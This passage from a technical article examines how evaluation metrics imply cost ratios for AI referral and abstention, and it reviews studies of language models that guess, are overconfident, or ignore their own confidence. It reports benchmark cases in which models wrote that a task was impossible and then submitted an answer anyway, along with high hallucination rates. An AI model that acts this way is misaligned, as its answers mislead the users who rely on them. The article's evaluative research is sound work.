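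F1 hides its ratio better. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of referrals that were needed) and recall (the share of needed referrals that the system made), which works out as

F1 = 2 × needed / (2 × needed + missed + unneeded).

Although the F1 formula gives missed and unneeded referrals equal weight, a developer who maximises F1 is applying R = 2/F1 − 1 rather than R = 1. This follows from a proof by Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, that a calibrated system gets its highest F1 at a threshold equal to half that F1. If A's operating point maximises its F1, its threshold is 0.421/2, or 21.1%, which implies R = 3.75.

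This ratio depends on how good the system is. For a perfect system, F1 is 1 and the ratio is 1. An AI that gives every case the same probability maximises F1 by referring everything, as Lipton and colleagues also show. In the hospital, that gives an F1 of 0.095 and a ratio of 20. A vendor who tuned each new release for F1 would therefore lower the implied harm of a miss every time the AI improved, even though a miss would harm patients as much as before.

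When a system maximises F1, its decision on one case also depends on the others in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case with a 10% probability of being positive. Maximising F1 classifies it as positive if it has the highest probability in its batch. If a large number of other cases have a probability of 50%, the best F1 is close to 2/3, the threshold rises to about a third, and the same case falls below it. Under a cost ratio, whether a patient's question goes to staff doesn't depend on what other patients ask that week.

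### Hand's objection to the area under the ROC curve

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen case that needs a human gets a higher score than one that doesn't. It summarises performance across all thresholds. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) calls the AUC fundamentally incoherent because it weights the severity of the two types of error differently for different classifiers.

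The problem arises because AUC averages the share of value questions caught over every possible share of routine cases referred. Suppose two systems each refer 10% of routine cases. A case exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of needing a human in the first system and a 20% chance in the second, so the first threshold is right for R = 19 and the second for R = 4. AUC gives the two points equal weight. *Using theoretical ROC curves for analysing machine learning binary classifiers* (2019) reviews this work and explains that AUC is an expected cost, but the costs built into it depend on the classifier's own distribution of scores.

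Hand's alternative, the *H measure*, averages cost over one distribution of ratios, the same for every classifier on a given problem. The 2012 version uses a beta distribution built from the shares of the two classes, which peaks where the threshold equals the base rate. For the hospital, the peak is at a threshold of 5%, or R = 19. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) reports that defenders of ROC analysis reject Hand's distribution as unnatural and have shown that AUC is consistent under slightly different assumptions. The dispute matters most to researchers who have no particular user in mind. Neither AUC nor the H measure is useful to a hospital that knows its R is above 20, since both average over ratios it has ruled out.

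### Cost curves

Drummond and Holte proposed plotting cost directly, in papers of 2000 and 2006. The horizontal axis of their *cost curve* combines the cost ratio with the base rate, π:

x = πR / (πR + 1 − π).

This maps every ratio from zero to infinity to a value from 0 to 1. For the hospital, where π is 5%, it simplifies to R/(R + 19). The vertical axis shows the system's cost as a fraction of the cost of getting every case wrong.

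A system with a fixed threshold is then a straight line from the share of routine cases it refers, on the left, to the share of value questions it misses, on the right. A's line rises from 0.105 to 0.20, while B's falls from 0.253 to 0.06. They cross at a height of 0.154 at x = 0.513, which is R = 20 again. A system that never refers has the diagonal from 0 up to 1, and one that refers everything has the diagonal from 1 down to 0. The plot shows which line is lowest at any ratio and by how much. For an AI with an adjustable threshold, each setting adds a line, and the curve follows whichever line is lowest at each x.

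The average height of a line is one minus the system's balanced accuracy. That average is 0.153 for A and 0.156 for B, so averaging the plot reproduces the near-tie in the table above and loses the information that makes the plot useful.

When an AI answers "yes" or "no" itself and refers only doubtful cases, three costs matter: the cost of a wrong "yes", of a wrong "no" and of a review. Three costs give two independent ratios, which need two axes, so the curve becomes a surface. Friedel, Rückert and Kramer worked out this version in 2006. *Stacked Confusion Reject Plots (SCORE)* (2024) describes a simpler plot, the *cost-reject curve*, which treats all wrong answers alike and shows a weighted average of the error rate and the rejection rate. In the hospital, with missed referrals as the errors, A and B tie when errors get 95.5% of the weight and rejections 4.5%. This matches the previous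 section's ratio of 21 because both calculations count every rejection.

### Crossover ratios and the base rate

Some systems can't supply a cost curve because they give a verdict without a score. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Balanced Accuracy*, faced this with models that inspect drone photographs of power-line parts. Each model answers "normal", "defective" or "cannot judge", and the last answer sends the photograph to manual review. The paper compares two models by their crossover ratio, extended to include the price of a review:

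crossover ratio = (extra false alarms + κ × extra reviews) / misses avoided,

where κ is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a false alarm. If the result is zero or negative, one model is better at every ratio.

Before any training on the task, a small model with two billion parameters called no defective part normal, but it raised false alarms on 70% of normal parts. A larger model from the same family missed 63% of defects and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal parts. The larger model had the higher balanced accuracy, 66.6% against 42.0%. In 1,000 test photographs, the small model avoids about 240 misses but raises 432 more false alarms and requires 222 more reviews. If reviews are free, the small model has the lower total cost when a miss costs more than 1.8 times as much as a false alarm (432/240). If a review costs as much as a false alarm, that threshold rises to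 2.7 (654/240).

A metric that doesn't penalize human reviews makes the small model look better than it is. The model never called a defective part normal, but it left 20% of defective parts unjudged. Zhang and colleagues point out that if refusals aren't penalized, a model can keep lowering its apparent risk by refusing to answer.

The base rate had a much larger effect. Defects made up 37.9% of the test photographs, but the paper puts reported rates on real lines one to two orders of magnitude lower. Assuming that the models' error rates stay the same, the crossover ratios are:

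| Share of parts with a defect | Reviews free | Review costs as much as a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 37.9% | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 13.7 |
| 5% | 20.9 | 28.5 |
| 1% | 108.8 | 147.5 |

When defects are rare, the small model can prevent only a few misses, but it can still raise false alarms on almost as many normal parts. Similarly, the hospital's systems A and B would tie at about R = 9.5 on a ward where 10% of cases are value questions, and at about R = 104 where only 1% are. As the first section showed, the threshold for an individual case depends only on R, but the choice between systems with fixed thresholds also depends on the mix of cases. A vendor whose test set has an unusually high share of value questions will therefore report a crossover value of R that is too low for an ordinary ward.

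### Net benefit

Medical researchers use a version of the same calculation. Vickers and Elkin introduced *decision curve analysis* in 2006 because, according to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, the usual statistics said little about clinical value and full decision analyses were too unwieldy for routine work. Their measure is *net benefit*, which *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* gives as

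net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t/(1 − t),

where n is the number of patients and t is the probability above which a doctor would act. For referrals, the true positives are needed referrals, the false positives are unneeded ones, and t/(1 − t) is 1/R. At R = 20:

- A scores 40/1,000 − (100/1,000)/20 = 0.040 − 0.005 = 0.035.
- B scores 47/1,000 − (240/1,000)/20 = 0.047 − 0.012 = 0.035.

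Never referring scores 0, and referring everything scores 0.0025. Both systems score 0.035, which is equivalent to making 35 needed referrals per 1,000 cases and no unneeded ones. The highest possible score is the base rate, 0.05. Net benefit equals the base rate minus cost/(nR), so at any given R it ranks systems the same way total cost does.

A *decision curve* plots net benefit against the threshold t, together with lines for treating everyone and treating no one. At each value of t, it applies that threshold to the model's predicted probabilities, so bad calibration lowers the curve. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models that predict prostate cancer on biopsy. One had the better AUC, 0.67 against 0.61, but its probabilities were somewhat miscalibrated, so AUC and calibration favored different models. A decision curve shows which model has the higher net benefit at the thresholds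 doctors would use.

The plot should cover only those thresholds. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* recommends a clinically meaningful range. It also argues that when a study samples patients with and without the disease at different rates, the data need reweighting before anyone calculates performance. A team that enriches its test set with value questions has to make the same correction.

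### Averaging over many ratios

A public benchmark has no particular user, so its designers may want a score that covers many ratios at once. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes one, the Behavioral Alignment Score, for language models that state their confidence in each answer. The score is based on a hypothetical user who accepts an answer only if the model's confidence is at least t. An accepted answer earns 1 if it is right and −t/(1 − t) if it is wrong, and a declined answer earns 0.

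The threshold t sets the penalty for accepting a wrong answer at R = t/(1 − t). If an answer has probability p of being right, accepting it scores p − (1 − p) × R on average, which is positive exactly when p is above t. R is also the cost ratio, because accepting a wrong answer loses R and declining a right one forgoes 1.

BAS then averages over all values of t from 0 to 1, with equal weight. For an answer with stated confidence s, the user accepts when t is below s, so only those values contribute:

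- A right answer scores the integral of 1 from 0 to s, which is s.
- A wrong answer scores the integral of −t/(1 − t) from 0 to s. Since t/(1 − t) = 1/(1 − t) − 1, this is s + ln(1 − s).

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −1.40 |
| 99% | 0.99 | −3.62 |
| 99.99% | 1.00 | −8.21 |

Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%, because the penalty for a wrong answer would otherwise be unlimited. They also prove that a model's expected score is highest when its stated confidence equals its probability of being right. A model that is right with probability p and states confidence s has an expected score of s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). The slope is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is zero only at s = p.

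Equal weight on t puts most of the weight on low values of R. Penalties above 9 get only 10% of the weight, because they need a t above 0.9. Half the weight falls on penalties below 1, where a wrong answer does less harm than a withheld right one. In the hospital's terms, 71% of the weight goes to ratios below 2.5, at which it should never refer anything, and less than 5% goes to ratios above 20. The size of the high penalties partly offsets this. A wrong answer at 99% confidence loses 3.62 points, of which 2.21 come from thresholds above 0.9. But a right answer gains little at those thresholds, so a model gets hardly any credit for being cautious in the way the hospital needs.

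The paper tests twelve language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, all twelve scored between 0.39 and 0.76. On SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, all twelve scored below zero, so a user would have done better by ignoring every answer. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same calibration error on SimpleQA (68.1% and 68.8%) and area under the risk-coverage curve (0.75 and 0.74), but Llama, which gave more of its wrong answers with near-certainty, scored −2.97, while Mistral scored −1.26.

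Recalibrating Llama's confidence on separate questions raised its score to 0.02, mostly because the model then withheld more answers. Llama was right on 19.4% of the questions, and a model that assigned 19.4% confidence to every answer would also score 0.02. Recalibration removed the false certainty without making the confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Wu and colleagues also tried adjusting the weights to 2t and 3t², which put 19% and 27% of the weight on penalties above 9, and proved that a system still scores best by being honest. The change did not alter the ranking of the three models they compared this way on any of the three tests, but it widened the gaps between them. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o's score fell from −5.06 to −13.61, while DeepSeek-R1's fell only from 0.45 to 0.33.

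An average over cost ratios also depends on the unit of cost, although the unit makes no difference at a single ratio. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) change the unit during training by multiplying all three rewards by (1 − t)^b and steadily raising b from 0 to 1. At every stage, the model should still answer exactly when p is above t. They start at b = 0, which gives the original penalty, because in their tests keeping b at 1 throughout could make it harder for the model to learn when to abstain. By the end, a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0, so the penalty can no longer grow without limit. Averaging these final rewards over t gives s − s²/2 for a right answer and −s²/2 for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 99% confidence now loses 0.49 instead of 3.62. Apart from a term for accuracy, the result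 is half the negative of the *Brier score*, the mean squared error of the stated probabilities. BAS and the Brier score can therefore be based on the same rule for when to answer, and they differ greatly because they give different weight to high ratios.

### Stating the penalty in the question

BAS applies the thresholds after the model has stated its confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) suggests telling the model the penalty and letting it decide whether to answer. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if more than t confident, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a mistake. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 (the paper mistakenly prints 2) and 9 at 0.9.

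Kalai and colleagues were responding to the way most benchmarks score "I don't know". It earns the same zero as a mistake, so a model can only gain by guessing. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". This scoring discourages caution more than measuring a referral system by its accuracy, which gives credit for a needed referral.

They argue for stating the penalty partly on practical grounds. The ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but that varies with the problem, application and users, so developers would never agree on one. If the question includes the penalty, the grading is fair even when the number is arbitrary. They also give a technical reason. When the penalty is unstated, a cautious model and a bold one each score higher at some ratios, as A and B do, and no imperfect model is best at all of them. A model that is given the penalty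 can adjust to it, so a single model may be best at every ratio.

A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), calls such questions *open rubric* and states the incentive as a reward. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and a mistake earns 0. Subtracting t and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty version, so the best behaviour is the same. But the two scores are not interchangeable when averaged over thresholds, because the reward version has the same compressed scale as He and colleagues' final rewards.

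To test the incentive, Kalai and colleagues gave four models the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA and tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer trying to rank high on a leaderboard would have dropped it. With the rubric stated, it improved every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. (At 0, where there is no reason to abstain, the model picked the better of its two answers instead.) Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9.

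BAS needs one run per model to cover every ratio, but it assumes that someone will apply a threshold to the model's stated confidence. Open rubrics need a separate run for each penalty, but they measure what the model does, which is closer to the behaviour that matters for an AI that decides on its own whether to refer a case.

### One ratio, a range or an average

A single ratio makes sense when a particular organisation will use the system and has settled on a value for R. The evaluator can then set each system's threshold for that ratio and report total cost or net benefit, alongside the figures for never referring and referring everything. Without those two baselines, readers may not notice that a system is worse than no system, as both A and B are when R is below 2.5.

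More often people agree only on a range. It then helps to know which crossover ratios fall inside the range and how large the loss is on either side. Suppose the hospital's managers place R between 15 and 30. If they buy B and the true ratio is 15, they lose 35 units a week compared with A. If they buy A and the true ratio is 30, they lose 70 compared with B. Unless they have a reason to favour the lower end, B is the safer purchase.

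For systems with adjustable thresholds, the evaluator should check the threshold at each cost ratio on real data. Belani (2009), in *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia*, did this for a vandalism filter, setting the cost of wrongly flagging a good edit at 1 to 50 times the cost of missing vandalism. The thresholds that worked best on the data were consistently higher than those the formula gave, even though Belani had calibrated the probabilities.

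Averages suit public benchmarks, whose designers can't know who will use the results. The designers should state the weights and the unit, and publish the count of each outcome so that a reader with a specific value of R can redo the calculation.

Some teams set limits instead of a ratio, although limits also imply a ratio, as the first section explained. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) caps the share of each class that a classifier may reject. Wu and Rus (2026), in *Safe to Stop?*, require a diagnostic agent to decide at least 70% of all cases and to be wrong in at most 25% of those it decides. On 367 emergency patients with abdominal pain, their method decided 78.8% of cases and got 16.9% of those wrong, compared with 30.8% when the agent diagnosed everyone. The result was exploratory, since the researchers had already seen the labels, and the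 method met both limits in only 6 of 20 repeated splits of the development data.

Per 100 patients, the method avoided about 17 wrong diagnoses and deferred 21 patients to a doctor. Ignoring the cost of tests, this is worthwhile if a wrong diagnosis is more than 1.2 times as bad as a deferral, and few doctors would dispute that it is. The limits alone don't show whether a stricter setting, with more deferrals and fewer errors, would have been even better.

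## How language models respond to stated costs

The methods so far assume that someone outside the system applies the threshold to its probabilities. An agent built on a language model usually decides whether to refer a case itself, and any cost ratio it gets is a sentence in its instructions. Suppose the hospital tells its AI that a missed referral is 20 times as bad as an unneeded one. The AI may estimate a case's chance of needing a human at 1% when it is 10%. It may estimate 10% correctly but use the wrong threshold, referring only cases above 50%. Or it may give a sound estimate when asked and then decide the case without using it.

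All three failures lead to missed referrals, so counting errors cannot distinguish them, but they need different remedies. Recalibration helps when the estimates are poor, while a wrong threshold needs training or clearer instructions. If a model doesn't use its own estimates, other software can make the decision for it.

### Thresholds when nobody states a cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose cost model appeared in the first section, tested eight language models from four families on records of real decisions. The models had to predict whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher.

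Each test had two turns. In the first, the model received a case and a hint about how predictable such cases were, then made a prediction. For example, the hint might be that a lender approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. In the second turn, the model saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. Because the hint gives the probability, models that get the same hint but escalate at very different rates probably have different thresholds for escalating.

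For each model, the researchers fitted a straight line to the escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. If every referral costs 1, that accuracy implies a cost ratio of 1/(1 − accuracy). Under the hospital's convention, the ratio is lower by 1.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied R |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
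| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

The models were not told a cost, so these are defaults, not mistakes. A buyer could not have guessed them from a model's size or maker, because the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model was much less cautious than its smaller version. At R = 20, the hospital's AI should decide a case alone only when it is at least 95% sure, and six of the eight models would do so when less sure than that. For the other two, the fitted line stays above one half even at perfect accuracy, which no cost ratio would justify. The single figure is a rough summary, since some models escalated more at certain higher accuracies than at lower ones.

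To measure the models' own estimates of their accuracy, the researchers removed the hint and found the hinted accuracy that would have produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 (66%) of 304 combinations of model and case type. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of Wikipedia comments. Because the method infers confidence from behaviour, it can't distinguish a model that overestimates its accuracy from one that has a sound estimate but doesn't act on it.

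### Adding the cost to the instructions

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong decision costs four times as much as an escalation (R = 4), so the right choice was to escalate whenever the hinted accuracy was below 75%. They also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. The table gives the share of right choices.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
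| No cost stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The first row is a weak baseline because the models were graded against a ratio they had not been given. The second row is more informative. Without reasoning, the Qwen model barely responded to the stated cost. Reasoning alone did not help either, because the model predicted better but also escalated less. Stating the cost and adding reasoning together raised its score by 17 points. The runs with extra reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.

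Fine-tuning worked even better. The researchers trained the Qwen model on worked examples showing how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by R and compare the result with 1. The examples covered six ratios from 2 to 50 and included no film data. After training, the model made the right choice every time in eleven of twelve combinations of dataset and wording, including all three with films, and 98.3% of the time in the twelfth.

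When the researchers took the hint away, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an accuracy it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. This hardly mattered at very high or low ratios, where any plausible accuracy leads to the same choice, but at R = 4 only 48–68% of its choices were right. The training had corrected the model's threshold but left its accuracy estimates as poor as before. A hospital AI would seldom have a reliable hint about each patient's question, so the 84% is the more relevant figure.

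An appendix reports tests of six models on moral dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups of people, and the model predicts which group a survey respondent would save. Content filters ruled out the two OpenAI models. The six models escalated 68–98% of the dilemmas with a hint and 71–100% without one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju interpret this as suitable caution about questions that have no objectively correct answer.

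Low accuracy could explain most of the escalation on the moral dilemmas. With a hint, the models predicted the respondent's choice only 61–70% of the time, and at that accuracy five of the six would escalate more than half their cases on any subject. The exception is Qwen3.5-9B, which was right 61% of the time, above its default threshold of 56%, yet escalated 68% of the dilemmas. This one result is weak evidence that a moral subject makes a model more willing to escalate. Knowing whether it does would be useful, because the hospital wants its value questions referred even when the AI could predict the answer.

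### Confidence that models state and don't use

Asking a model for its confidence helps show whether a poor decision came from a bad confidence estimate or from not using the estimate. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models this way. The instructions used the penalty scoring from the previous section, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of up to 100 for a wrong answer. When the penalty is 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

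The models almost never abstained at any penalty, so they had heavy losses on hard questions. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, and it shouldn't have, because a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. The base instructions asked for the model's "best answer", which may have encouraged answering, but a second version that told the models to use their confidence and abstain if it was too low made almost no difference.

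The researchers then ignored the models' choices to answer or abstain and applied the correct threshold to the confidence each model stated. The table shows four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The scores are points divided by one plus the penalty. Abstaining from every question scores 0, and a perfect model could score at most 0.09.

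| Model | Its own choices | Threshold applied to its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.78 | −0.46 |

The gap between the columns is how much a model lost by not using its confidence estimate. Any remaining shortfall below zero is mostly due to a bad estimate. Almost all of GPT-5-nano's losses came from not using its estimate, while more than half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's came from overconfidence.

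Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their uncertainty but fail to act on it. That conclusion is too favorable to the models on this exam, because their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 47 to 85 percentage points on average. GPT-5-nano did well under the enforced threshold largely because its average confidence was 51%, so the threshold made it abstain on nearly every question. Most of the models were much better calibrated on graduate-level science questions, and enforcing the threshold still helped all ten there, but by less.

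*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026, offers an explanation for the unused estimates. It tested 2024 models on multiple-choice questions under various scoring rules. In the most extreme case, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so a model could only lose by answering. On graduate-level science questions, two of the three models still refused only 6–7% of the time, and the third refused 42%.

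The researchers then replaced the science questions with a gamble under the same payoffs, in which one of four boxes held a prize. The models now refused 93–99% of the time. They worked out the expected value in 95 of 100 sampled responses to the gamble, but in only 4 of 100 responses to the science questions. In one response to a science question, the model put its confidence at 95% and argued that the possible loss of 8 points outweighed the possible gain of 1, although answering was worth (0.95 × 1) − (0.05 × 8) = 0.55 points on average. The models could do the calculation but seldom did it while also working on a hard question.

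Splitting the work into three separate calls raised the models' average scores. The first call answered the question, the second estimated confidence and the third decided whether to submit the answer. With a penalty of 8, the average score of six models rose from −0.57 to −0.16 on medical licensing questions and from −3.47 to −1.31 on the science questions. Putting the same three steps into a single prompt gave no consistent gain. Even with separate calls, the average on both tests was below the 0 that a model would have scored by refusing every question.

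Both studies suggest that a team should ask the model for a probability and let ordinary software compare it with the threshold. The software will always apply the ratio the team has chosen, but it can't correct the model's probabilities, so the team still needs to check them against outcomes.

### Agents that must notice what they don't know

In those experiments the model got a complete question and an explicit choice between answering and declining. An agent doing a long task has to notice for itself that there is something to refer. *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks. Annotators planted 1,131 gaps in the tasks, usually three to five in each. Of the gaps, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. For example, one task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick".

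The agent can question a simulated human, which is a language model given a list of the gaps and their answers. The simulated human answers only questions that target a specific gap. The researchers kept a task only if agents nearly always failed it without asking questions and at least one model usually solved it when given all the answers.

The table shows how often four models solved a task within three attempts. It also gives the share of gaps they resolved by asking (recall), the share of their questions that targeted a gap (precision), and the harmonic mean of the two, which Trinh and colleagues call Ask-F1.

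| Model and task | Solved with all answers supplied | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Database* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 58% |
| *Programming* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% | 33% |
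| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% | 30% |

The drop in solved tasks is large partly by design, because an agent must resolve every gap to succeed. If a model had an independent 80% chance of finding each gap, it would find all four in a four-gap task about 41% of the time. But none of these four models found more than 61% of the gaps.

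A longer leaderboard in the same paper includes two newer models, which their developers have since replaced too. When the models had to ask, GPT-5.5 solved 29% of all the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 27%, compared with 24% for Opus 4.6. Most of the progress was in programming, where GPT-5.5 solved 32%, up from 1% for GPT-5.4.

Trinh and colleagues classified more than 3,600 failures with the help of a language model. The GPT models mostly worked from false assumptions and showed no sign of noticing a gap, which is a failure of estimation. Claude more often wrote that it was stuck or that the task was impossible, then submitted an answer anyway, which is a failure to use its own estimate. The contrast was clearest when the agents could not ask. When they could, submitting an answer despite evidence that it was wrong made up 40% of Claude's failures to pursue the right goal on database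 tasks, compared with 29–35% for the other models, though Claude's share comes from only 20 failures.

Many gaps became apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the database gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. An agent that decided once, at the start, whether to refer would therefore miss most of them. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) works out how the threshold for handing over should change during a task when a weaker model can hand over to a stronger one. In a simple version of his rule, an agent with more work ahead should hand over more readily, because finishing the task alone also has a cost. Suppose an error costs 20 times as much as handing over, and the stronger model is always right. At the end of the task, the agent should hand over if its chance of success is below 95%. If the remaining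 work would cost half as much as handing over, the threshold rises to 97.5%.

Shaikh also proves a bound on how much poor calibration can add to the cost, and argues that better estimates matter more than a better decision rule. That holds for an agent that follows the rule, but the models Wang and colleagues tested mostly did not follow it.

### What Ask-F1 assumes

Trinh and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that an agent cannot score well by asking about everything. In their example, an agent that finds four of five gaps with 50 questions scores 14.5%. But the formula gives an irrelevant question the same weight as an unresolved gap, even though in their test one unresolved gap makes the agent fail the task, while an irrelevant question only takes a little of someone's time.

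Suppose a task has four gaps. One agent asks three questions, all relevant, and leaves one gap unresolved, for a precision of 100%, a recall of 75% and an Ask-F1 of 86%. Another asks eight questions, four of which resolve the four gaps, for a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an Ask-F1 of 67%. The first agent scores higher even though the unresolved gap means it must fail the task. The second asked four more irrelevant questions to resolve one more gap, so it is better whenever an unresolved gap is more than four times as bad as an irrelevant question.

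The published results show a similar reversal on the programming tasks, where Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models but solved the most tasks. It asked 4.7 questions per task, against 1.5 to 2.7 for the others, and most of its questions were irrelevant. A weighted F1 would reflect the costs better. If an unresolved gap counts four times as much as an irrelevant question, the two agents in the example score 79% and 83%, which reverses their order. As with ordinary F1, though, a developer who maximises the score trades one error against the other at a ratio that depends partly on how good the agent is.

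The reward that Trinh and colleagues used in training weighs missed gaps and irrelevant questions less equally than their metric does. They trained Qwen3-32B on 120 tasks of one type, giving it 0.3 for each relevant question, −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds one more adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, which is 5.5 times the penalty for an irrelevant question. At that ratio, asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of being relevant.

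Training improved both precision and recall on 30 held-out tasks, and the model solved more of them. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in programming tasks, and vice versa. This suggests that the model learned something general about when to ask, although the test was small and annotators had planted every gap in the tasks.

### Guessing in late 2026

The most recent figures come from a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The model is told to answer only if it is confident. It is also told that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not how much better.

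The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. A wrong answer therefore loses as much as a right answer gains, which implies R = 1 and a threshold of 50%. Even with this mild penalty, only three of 36 models scored above zero in November 2025, so a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth.

The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

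| Date | Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5 (high effort) | 81% |
| November 2025 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 26% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 51% |
| Late October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Late October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The September figures are from Artificial Analysis (2026) and the October figures are from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The October figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones because Artificial Analysis updated the question set that month, removing questions that had become too easy and revising ambiguous ones.

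Current models still differ very widely, and the differences don't match how much the models know. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in late October, at 68%, and a score of 46, so it must have answered 22% of the questions wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. The two scores are fairly close at R = 1, but if each wrong answer lost 9 points, the same answers would give Gemini about 18 and Claude −130, far below the 0 for abstaining from every question. Claude might have abstained more if the instructions had stated that penalty, but the test doesn't include that condition.

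The hallucination rate measures wrong answers but not the right answers a model withholds, so a model that never answers has a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in October but was not among the top three on the main score. The firm's overall ranking gives accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination 5%. These weights do not set a fixed cost ratio, because how much one more wrong answer raises the hallucination rate depends on how many questions the model gets right.

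AA-Omniscience also can't show why a model guesses. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 51% could come from overconfidence, a low threshold for answering, or a failure to use its confidence when deciding whether to answer. To find out, an evaluator would have to ask current models for their confidence and vary the stated penalty, as Wang and colleagues did with the models of early 2026.

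## Training a system to defer

The methods described so far don't account for human reviewers' mistakes, which are more common on some cases than on others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced *learning to defer*, which trains a system to compare its own expected error on a case with that of the person who would receive it.

### Comparing the model with the reviewer

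Suppose each case has a right answer, which the model and the human may both get wrong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define a *system loss* that covers both. With a cost for consulting the human, it is

loss = (1 − r) × E_M + r × (E_H + c),

where r is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it keeps the case, E_M is 1 if the model is wrong, E_H is 1 if the human is wrong, and c is the cost of a consultation. The best rule follows in three steps.

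1. If the system keeps the case, it should give its most likely answer. The expected loss is then the model's chance of error, e_M.
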